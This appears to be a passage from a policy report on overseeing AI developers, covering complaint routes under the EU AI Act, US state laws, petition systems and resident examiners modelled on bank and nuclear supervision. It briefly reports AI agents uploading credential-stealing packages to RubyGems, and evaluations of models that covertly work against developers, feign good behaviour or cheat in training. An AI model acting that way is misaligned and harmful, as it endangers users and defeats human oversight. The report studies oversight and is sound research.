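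Complainants also tend to report only one kind of mistake. Cameron and Gordon describe an economic model by Canice Prendergast in which an official's clients complain when the official wrongly refuses them a benefit, but never when the official wrongly grants one. Students do the same with their grades. An AI developer's customers would similarly complain if missing documentation held up their own product, but would have little reason to complain if the developer cut testing short to release a useful model a month early. A regulator that relied only on customers' complaints would therefore hear much more about documentation than about catastrophic risk.

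Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998) argue in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* that regulatory decisions become biased and inconsistent when overseers rely on simple signals about a complicated subject. "This developer is unsafe" is a very simple signal. A complaint that identifies the developer's promise, the model and the missing test gives the regulator much more information.

### When an alarm is believable

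A complainant may be wrong or lying. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) worked out when an overseer can learn anything from someone who may have reasons to mislead.

In their model, an agency has proposed a new policy, and a legislator must accept it or keep the old one without knowing which suits her better. An informed outsider, the fire alarm, tells her that the new policy is "better" or "worse", and may be lying. With some probability, a verifier then reveals the truth, and an outsider who lied is penalized. If no verifier appears, the legislator can pay to investigate for herself or decide without investigating.

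Four things help her to learn from the alarm:

- a penalty for lying
- an informed person's costly action, since people rarely pay for something that makes no difference to them
- a likelihood that she and the outsider want the same outcome
- a chance that someone will check the message

Apart from some extreme cases, no one of these is necessary or sufficient. But if all four are missing, she learns nothing.

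The penalty and the chance of checking work together, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a company would gain *g* if a regulator believed its false complaint about a rival. The regulator uncovers the lie with probability *v*, in which case the company gains nothing and loses *t* in fines or reputation. Lying pays only if

(1 − *v*)*g* > *vt*, or *g* > *vt*/(1 − *v*).

If a complainant gains from a lie only when it goes undetected, then with a €200,000 penalty and a 20% chance of exposure, lying pays whenever the gain exceeds €50,000. Quadrupling the penalty raises that threshold to €200,000, while quadrupling the chance of exposure to 80% raises it to €800,000. A regulator's ability to check complaints may therefore deter false ones more than heavy penalties do. But a company could gain far more than €800,000 by delaying a competitor's flagship model, so regulators should be especially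 careful with complaints from rivals.

Some complaints about AI developers would be easy to check. If a developer's framework includes a promise to run a particular test before release, the regulator can ask for the results. A claim that the developer has underestimated the danger of its model is much harder to settle, and it concerns adequacy rather than compliance.

Lupia and McCubbins also suggest setting informed people with opposing interests against each other, since each has a reason to expose the other's lies. A developer will answer a complaint against it. But the complainant can't easily contradict that answer without seeing the developer's records, so the regulator still needs the power to get them.

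### The European routes

The EU has the most developed system for reporting problems with AI models. *Article 89*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives "downstream providers", companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model, the right to complain about alleged breaches of the AI Act. If a software firm builds a medical assistant on another company's model and cannot get the documentation it needs, its complaint would proceed roughly as follows.

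1. The firm emails a signed form to the AI Office. It explains why it counts as a downstream provider, which rules the model's provider has broken and what happened, ideally with documents. It gets back a reference number.
2. The Commission examines the complaint. It tells the firm if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit.
3. If the complaint looks serious, the Commission may ask the model's provider for information, and may hold what the act calls a structured dialogue with it first.
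4. If the answers are not enough, the Commission may evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the model's weights, its source code and the same access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.
5. The Commission may open formal proceedings, but can take the previous two steps without doing so. If it reaches preliminary findings against the provider, it must allow at least 21 days for a written reply before imposing a fine.

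The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In urgent cases the Commission can also act before opening proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market because of an apparent breach. A complaint can therefore lead to a fine or a market restriction, but the Commission decides whether to impose either.

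If the European Commission opened proceedings because of a complaint, it must also let the complainant comment before closing them without a decision against the provider. The Commission did not give this right to a firm whose complaint never led to proceedings, so that firm may never learn what the Commission thought of its evidence.

The complaint is not anonymous, and the accused provider can get access to the file. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing a case. A small firm might well hesitate to accuse the supplier it depends on. By Lupia and McCubbins's reasoning, though, the risk makes its complaint more believable, since a firm would be unlikely to take that risk on a whim.

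The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for stricter regulation as a model with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* says that the Commission appointed the panel, which has up to 60 members, on 1 June 2026. An alert requires at least a simple majority of the panel, according to the recitals that IBF Solutions (2025) reproduces. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, which would help it turn a suspicion into an alert. The AI Act mentions alerts as a particular reason for the Commission to evaluate a model for systemic risk, so the Commission probably takes them more seriously than a customer's complaint.

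The panel partly makes up for the customers' bias, because its members are experts who worry about dangers that no customer would report. But each alert needs a majority, so the panel won't act on every rumour, and one concerned expert cannot issue an alert alone.

Most other people have no formal way to complain about a model provider. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to individuals and organisations, but it covers AI systems and expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. If a company runs a chatbot on its own model, a member of the public can complain that the chatbot breaks the rules for AI systems, but not that the company skipped its assessment of the model's systemic risks.

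Even the victims of an incident may have no formal way to complain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of software packages to RubyGems, a public registry, in May 2026. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office. The people who run the registry would be natural complainants, but they cannot use the downstream channel unless they also build an AI system on the model. They could still write to the Commission, which could act on the letter or ignore it.

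### Public reports and hotlines in the United States

In the three US states, a member of the public's report of a critical safety incident may not lead to any investigation. LawAI points out that California's SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The public gets only an annual summary of combined data, so someone who reports an incident may not be able to tell from it whether anyone investigated.

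This may change, because California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend amendments to the law. LawAI proposes letting the emergency office compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate specific questions, bring in outside experts and publish what it finds. The proposal would also make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years. These powers matter more to a complaint system than a better form would, because an official who cannot demand records has no good way to tell a true report from a false one.

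In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a broader channel, a single online portal where consumers in all 50 states could describe their experiences with AI products. He would like the states to run it together, perhaps through the National Association of Attorneys General, so that reports arrive in a standard form. He prefers a dedicated service to an extra page on an existing complaints site because people would find it more easily and their reports would reach the right officials sooner.

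Frazier wants the hotline to collect good experiences as well as bad ones. He worries that vivid news stories distort policy but accepts that the people who write in may not be typical. He also wants staff to check submissions for fakes and keep personal details out of anything published.

A hotline like this could be useful for catching false advertising, scams and patterns of harm, which is what Frazier designed it for, but it would be less useful for reviewing compliance with safety frameworks. Users may notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can't tell whether the developer ran the biological-weapons evaluation it promised, though their reports might give the attorney general a reason to ask the developer.

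| Route | Who may use it | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU downstream complaint | Companies that build AI systems on the model | Ordinary users, researchers, charities, and victims who don't build on the model |
| EU scientific panel alert | A majority of the panel | Everyone else, including a minority of the panel |
| EU general complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches of the duties on model providers |
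| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider; may be anonymous | Members of the public |
| State incident channels | Any member of the public | Breaches that are not critical safety incidents |
| Frazier's proposed hotline | Consumers in any state | Anything a consumer cannot see |

Anyone can also write directly to a state attorney general, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has complained about OpenAI. The sender doesn't need to show a personal stake in the case, but the attorney general doesn't have to reply.

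### What the regulator owes the complainant

Complaints and petitions are useful only if someone responds to them. A legislature can let the regulator decide how to respond, require it to give reasons for its decision, set a deadline, or let a dissatisfied complainant appeal.

In the United States, regulators by default have almost full discretion over whether to act on a complaint. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. There is good reason for this discretion, since a regulator has limited staff and knows about other cases that the complainant doesn't. If it had to act on every complaint, the most persistent complainants would set its priorities. But a regulator with full discretion can ignore a sound complaint because the developer is politically powerful, and nobody outside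 the agency would be able to tell.

Under section 2.206 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, anyone may petition it to take action against a nuclear plant or other licensee, for instance by suspending the licence. The responsible director must, within "a reasonable time", either start a proceeding or explain in writing why not. The petitioner cannot appeal to the commissioners, although they may review the decision on their own initiative. Federal appeals courts, relying on *Heckler*, have generally declined to review refusals to start a proceeding.

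Petitioners seldom get what they ask for. The commission's inspector general reported in a 2017 audit that the commission had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. One of these came from seven of the commission's own electrical engineers, acting as private citizens, who asked it to make plants fix a weakness in their power supplies or shut down. Since even they didn't get an order, an ordinary neighbour of a nuclear plant is unlikely to get one.

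Still, zero orders from 38 petitions doesn't prove the commission ignored real dangers. Petitioners often ask for drastic remedies such as a shutdown, and a plant may fix a problem without an order. The commission also keeps inspectors at every operating plant, so it may already know about many of the problems outsiders raise. An AI regulator without inspectors would probably learn more from petitions. But the nuclear record suggests that a duty to give reasons will not by itself produce many reviews.

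The United Kingdom set a deadline for responding to certain complaints but restricted who can make them. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a consumer body designated by the government, such as Which? or Citizens Advice, can make a "super-complaint" that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority must publish a response within 90 days, saying what it will do, if anything, and why. Parliament has since created versions of the procedure for financial services, policing and online safety.

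Several super-complaints have led to real changes. In 2005, Citizens Advice complained about payment protection insurance, which lenders were selling to borrowers who often didn't need it. The complaint led to a market study, then a full competition inquiry, and eventually a ban on selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. In 2018, the same charity complained that companies were overcharging loyal customers by about £4 billion a year in five markets, and the authority agreed within the 90 days that there was a serious problem. But a super-complaint doesn't guarantee action. In 2009, the Campaign for Real Ale, a beer drinkers' group, complained about contracts that tie pubs to particular suppliers. The regulator at the time refused to act, reconsidered after the group went to a tribunal, and refused again.

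Super-complaints work largely because the government designates who can make them. A designated body that expects to complain again has a reputation to protect, and the government chooses bodies that share the regulator's concern for consumers. These are two of the conditions that Lupia and McCubbins identified. However, the government could refuse to designate its critics. Super-complaints also concern whole markets rather than a particular company's breach, so they needn't depend on secret records. Citizens Advice could use prices it compared itself, but an AI watchdog can't look up whether a developer held its safety meeting.

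European data protection law goes furthest in giving complainants rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, anyone who believes an organisation has misused their personal data can complain to a national authority. The authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant the outcome within a reasonable period. If three months pass without news of progress or an outcome, the complainant can go to court. They can also challenge the authority's decision, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that national courts must review such decisions in full. But the same court held in 2024 that an authority need not impose a fine or other corrective measure for every breach it finds.

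The general complaints route under the AI Act is weaker. Authorities must take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance and handle them under their own procedures, according to Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024). The Commission could offer more. When it rejects a complaint under EU competition law, it must tell the complainant why, consider their reply and, if they persist, issue a decision that they can challenge in court. It does this without investigating every complaint.

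Data protection rights suit people whose own data is at stake, and a right to appeal every refusal could keep an AI regulator in constant litigation. A more modest system for AI might let designated bodies petition for a review and require the regulator to publish an answer within 90 days. What the answer must contain would matter more than the exact deadline. If a petitioner claims that a developer skipped a promised test, the regulator should have to ask for the test results before it can refuse, and then say whether it saw them. It could do that in an afternoon, and the public would learn something even from a refusal. Without that duty, the regulator could dismiss petitions for lack of evidence that only the developer has.

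### Abuse and overload

The usual objection is that companies will use such rights against their rivals. This has happened at the US Food and Drug Administration, where anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the agency to act or to refrain from acting. Makers of brand-name drugs used these petitions to raise doubts about cheaper generic copies shortly before the agency was due to approve them. While the agency prepared its answer, the brand-name company could keep selling without the new competitor. For a popular drug, each month of delay was worth far more than the petition cost to write.

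Congress responded in 2007 with several filters for petitions that could affect a pending generic drug:

- The agency may not delay approval because of a petition unless it finds that a delay is necessary to protect public health.
- Petitioners must certify when they learned of the information they rely on and who is paying them.
- The agency must give a final answer within a fixed period, originally 180 days and now 150.
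- It may reject a petition outright if the main purpose is delay and the petition raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

The companies kept filing petitions of this type. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti's *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (2016) found that brand-name companies filed 92% of them from 2011 to 2015, and that the agency denied 92%. The power to reject petitions outright has been little help. The agency finds it extremely difficult to show that a petition meets both parts of the test, because a competent lawyer can nearly always include one valid scientific question.

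The rule against automatic delay addresses the source of the problem by reducing what a company gains from filing. An AI regulator could adopt it from the beginning, so that a petition never holds up a model's release unless the regulator has independently found a reason to stop it. The EU's power to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings needs some care, because a rival might time its complaint for the week before a launch. The rival would still have to persuade the Commission that there was an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious harm.

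The number of complaints can be a separate problem. Cameron and Gordon discuss research on judges who dissent to alert a higher court, in which a judge who does this too often loses the court's attention. Language models make the problem worse because one person can now produce hundreds of fluent, plausible complaints in a day. It helps to require names and contact details, ask which specific promise the developer broke, and let the regulator answer identical complaints together.

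A simple limit on the number of complaints per person would be cruder. A data protection authority refused a complaint as excessive from an Austrian who had already filed 77 in about 20 months. The EU's Court of Justice held in January 2025 that the number alone did not justify refusal, and that the authority had to show an abusive intention. That seems right for AI as well, because a watchdog group that reads every framework closely might have a good reason to file more complaints than everyone else put together.

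### Going to court instead

A complainant who gets no answer from a regulator might prefer to sue the developer, since a court has to rule on claims properly before it. The state AI safety laws largely prevent this. New York and Illinois bar private suits over violations, and California, though it has no express bar, reserves civil penalties to the attorney general. Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. An engineer fired for reporting a breach can therefore sue over the firing but cannot claim a penalty for the breach.

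Legislators have reasons to bar private suits. Suits could multiply around every vague sentence in a framework, and companies would respond by promising less. But under these bars, a complaint that a company broke its framework goes forward only if one elected official has the time and will to pursue it.

Private parties can also sue under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. They can seek an injunction or their money back, but not damages. Since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court made this easier for campaigning organisations by holding that staff time diverted to countering the practice can count as a loss.

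Nonprofits including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal reports that they are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

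The plaintiffs are requesting much more than a compliance review. A court could decide whether the companies' conduct is unfair without considering whether they followed their safety frameworks. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs might obtain internal records that no complaint would have given them, but probably after a long fight over what the companies must hand over.

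A narrower suit could focus on compliance. The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs base an unfair-competition claim on the breach of another law, sometimes one they could not enforce directly. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed such a claim over a federal banking law after Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it. A plaintiff could try the same with a developer's duty to follow its framework. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, and the plaintiff would still have to show a loss of money or property, which is difficult when the breach is a failure to run a test.

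## The case for permanent examiners and for combined triggers

Some people think it is a mistake to choose between scheduled and complaint-based reviews, because an examiner based permanently at the developer needs neither a schedule nor a complaint. In the earlier example, a developer switches off its misuse monitoring for two months. A yearly auditor might find out ten months too late, and an outsider would probably never hear of it. A permanent examiner could notice within days.

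AI developers have usually brought in outside evaluators after training, shortly before a launch. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many safety researchers, including those at the evaluation group Apollo Research, believe OpenAI could have avoided the Hugging Face breach if outside observers had been permanently inside the company. Nobody can know whether they are right, but the breach started in internal testing, which evaluators who arrive just before a launch seldom see.

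Permanent examiners still have to decide what to check first. Suppose a resident team has 100 commitments to cover and can check five a week. It checks each commitment once every 20 weeks, so a nine-week breach that starts at a random time has a 9 in 20 chance, or 45%, of still being under way when the team checks for it. If the records are honest, the team will find the other breaches after they end, and always within 20 weeks of their start. That is much better than a year, but the team is still following a schedule, and it would do better if it could use tips and incidents to decide where to look first. US bank and nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades.

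### Examiners inside the largest banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps a resident team at each of the largest ones. The Federal Reserve assigns its own teams to the companies that own those banks. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that about 70 OCC staff and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were working inside JPMorgan Chase.

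National bank examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers. Congress lets banks give examiners documents covered by lawyer-client privilege without losing the privilege against anyone else. The examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, so the public rarely learns what the examiners found. The OCC normally moves the head of a resident team to another post after five years.

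Even with resident teams in place, federal law requires a full on-site examination of every large bank at least once every 12 months, and the teams' work during the year contributes to it.

There is decent evidence that closer supervision makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the supervisors' time, with similar banks that are not among the largest in their districts. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier earnings, but did not grow more slowly or make less profit. The study measured the attention banks received, not where examiners worked, so it supports having more examiners more clearly than it supports stationing them at the bank.

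Even a large team of examiners can miss the office where large losses occur. In 2012, traders in JPMorgan's chief investment office lost about $6 billion, and according to the *Times*, regulators had not stationed any of their roughly 110 people there.

### Inspectors at every nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the practice after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Each operating site has at least two resident inspectors. They watch control-room shifts, walk through the plant, read its maintenance records and check how it deals with faults. Specialists in subjects such as fire protection visit from elsewhere in the agency. An inspector may stay at one site for no more than seven years.

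The commission's rules require a plant to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to ordinary security and safety checks. The plant must also provide free office space. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way, which helps prevent companies from behaving well only when they know a visit is coming. Inspectors may also talk to workers in private.

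Residents carry out only part of a larger programme, which the commission introduced in 2000 and which combines several triggers. President Trump ordered the commission in May 2025 to revise it and cut unnecessary burdens, so some of the details may have changed. The original design had three parts:

- Every plant gets a baseline programme of inspections, however good its record. Plants also report a set of performance indicators every quarter.
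- A plant with poor findings or indicators gets supplemental inspections on top of the baseline, and these grow broader as the problems grow more serious.
- After a significant event, the commission can send a special inspection team. It decides partly by estimating how close the event came to damaging the reactor core. A chance of about one in a million can be enough, and higher estimates call for larger teams.

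The commission grades each finding with a colour. For findings about the reactor itself, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the estimated yearly chance of core damage.

| Colour | Increase in yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The plant fixes it; baseline inspections continue |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors check that the plant has found the cause and fixed it |
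| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A wider inspection, including whether the same fault exists elsewhere |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A broad team inspection of how the plant manages safety |

If performance becomes unacceptable, the commission can keep the plant shut. It also takes petitions and allegations from workers and the public, so it combines nearly every trigger. This counts against the strongest version of the argument for resident inspectors, which is that they make other triggers unnecessary. The commission has two people permanently at every site and still inspects on a schedule, responds to events and takes complaints.

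The Illinois audit of AI developers resembles the baseline programme without the other two parts. If an auditor finds a serious deviation, the developer's next audit is the following year, the same as for a developer with a clean record. A legislature could easily add a follow-up inspection after a bad report. Grading the findings would be harder, because nobody can estimate how much skipping a biological-weapons test raises the chance of a catastrophe. An AI regulator would need cruder criteria, such as whether the broken promise concerned a safeguard or only a document, and whether the model was already in use.

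The nuclear programme has also failed badly at least once. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years even though the plant had resident inspectors, and the commission had given the plant good ratings.

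### METR at Anthropic

Two AI companies, first Anthropic and then another, set up voluntary versions of resident examination in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs as an early step. On 15 October the company announced that it had let in six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

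The six METR evaluators at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the last of these because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the resident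 team is doing, perhaps for the same reason.

METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two set beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may also state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

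METR's team is the top level of a three-tier system:

1. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish.
2. Those in the middle receive more information and may publish without permission.
3. The top level adds access similar to an employee's. METR is the only member so far.

Infobae reports that Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model is pretending to be well behaved.

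Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner can get almost any document and her agency can punish the bank, while METR's team has no power to compel or punish. The team can, however, tell the public a good deal about what it finds, which a bank examiner can't do. If it discovers that Anthropic has broken a promise in its safety framework, it can say so in a report, but it has to rely on customers, journalists or an attorney general to respond.

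How much the public learns will depend on the redactions. A separate METR report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. He may well be right, but readers had to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence. The resident team's reports could end up in the same position if the narrow categories prove broader in practice.

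### OpenAI's four assessors

Soon after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at his company as well. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
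| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | One training run; a broader second assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

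(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results, which can also teach it to cheat.)

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. To test them, Apollo gets relevant code, training data, results and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

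Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer on the approved list mentions that her team skipped a check. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

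Critics say all this is much less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI fired two other safety researchers around the same time, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration, and thezvi argues that the firings could make the remaining staff nervous about talking to assessors even when they have permission.

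OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. There are good reasons to begin cautiously, since an outsider who can read everything could also leak secrets. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the risk of leaks doesn't explain why assessors need the company's confirmation before publishing what an employee told them, since OpenAI could remove secrets from a report without deciding which conversations count as evidence.

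thezvi makes a more basic criticism, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They are therefore not compliance reviews, although they may turn up evidence that a compliance reviewer would want. METR's remit at Anthropic does cover the company's practices, so it could include such a check.

Work inside the companies has already been useful, since METR staff have found previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI each use to monitor their own AI agents.

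### What the White House accord requires

OpenAI described its programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of checks:

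1. internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, including controls to stop them hacking other systems
2. an internal team to make sure the controls work and problems get fixed
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator, to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive the reports

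The third layer is close to a compliance review, because the outsider compares the company's controls with what the company intended them to do. A developer with weak controls that worked as planned would pass. The clause does not specify how often the assessments should happen or who should do them, and it sends the results to a board committee rather than to the public. Either a two-week visit every few years or a permanent team might satisfy it.

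Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the signers did not define independence or say how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that a firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but she is right that the signers left this gap.

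The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signers accepted that turning the commitments into law over time may make sense.

### Who can end these arrangements

Banks can't dismiss their examiners, and federal rules require nuclear plants to admit inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI admit their assessors voluntarily, and no law prevents either company from ending the arrangement or declining to renew it. OpenAI's arrangements will expire without any decision to end them, Apollo's after four months and Transluce's after six weeks.

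Voluntary access has lapsed before. Anthropic had previously worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but declined to let it test the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the refusal caused concern inside the British government.

Removing a resident team would attract more attention than refusing a single test. Anthropic has praised the arrangement in public, METR has its own audience, and journalists would ask why six people had left. The prospect of that attention probably protects METR from being expelled on a whim. It protects less well against a gradual loss of access, in which METR keeps its laptops but is left out of the most informative meetings. It is weakest when METR is about to report something that would damage the company more than the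 embarrassment of expelling it.

A developer that wanted to reassure people could write the arrangement into its safety framework. In California, it would then have to either keep the arrangement or publish a change to the framework, with its reasons. This is much weaker than a bank examiner's legal right to be there, but it would make it unlawful for the developer to end the arrangement without disclosing the change.

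Periodic reviews are a cheaper alternative to permanent examiners. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. The report covers each company as a whole rather than a particular model, and METR designed the exercise to recur periodically rather than follow product launches. But participants had to approve the release of any non-public information, and each could presumably stay out of the next round.

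### Are six people enough?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that reviewers with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee, so a small team that also designs its own tests would spend most of its time keeping up and would inevitably leave things unreviewed. He wants Anthropic to add people as its models become more capable.

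Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they may not need to. Two resident inspectors can't check everything at a nuclear plant either, but they know the place well enough to notice when something is odd, and specialists then come to investigate. The six at Anthropic have no comparable agency behind them, which seems a more serious weakness than the team's size. They can ask METR's management for help, but colleagues elsewhere in METR are walled off from the work. JPMorgan's experience suggests that a larger team also needs good judgement about where to place its examiners. A fast-growing company could easily open a research group that no examiner had thought to visit.

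### Examiners who come to side with the company

Examiners who spend years in a company's offices may start to adopt its views. They like the people they work with, depend on them for information and perhaps hope to work for the company one day. Economists call this regulatory capture, and there are many examples in bank supervision.

In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim was free to interview staff, and he reported that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for and following up problems. One staff member told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim also found that staff were afraid to speak out and that seeking consensus weakened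 their conclusions.

Three weeks is much shorter than the five years after which the OCC rotates its team leaders, or the seven years a nuclear inspector may stay. Rotation can break up long friendships, but it can't do much about a culture that new arrivals absorb in their first month. Another drawback is that examiners who leave take their knowledge of the company with them.

After Beim's report, the New York Fed hired new examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding and fired her in 2012 when she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in the parts that journalists broadcast in 2014, supervisors were strikingly deferential to Goldman. The New York Fed denied that it had fired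 her over her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

An examiner's hope of a job at the bank is easier to regulate. In 2004 a US Senate investigation found that the OCC's chief examiner at Riggs Bank, which had hidden money for the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, had become more of an advocate for the bank than a regulator. He had then gone to work there. Congress responded by barring senior examiners, for one year after they leave their agency, from taking a job at a bank they had recently supervised.

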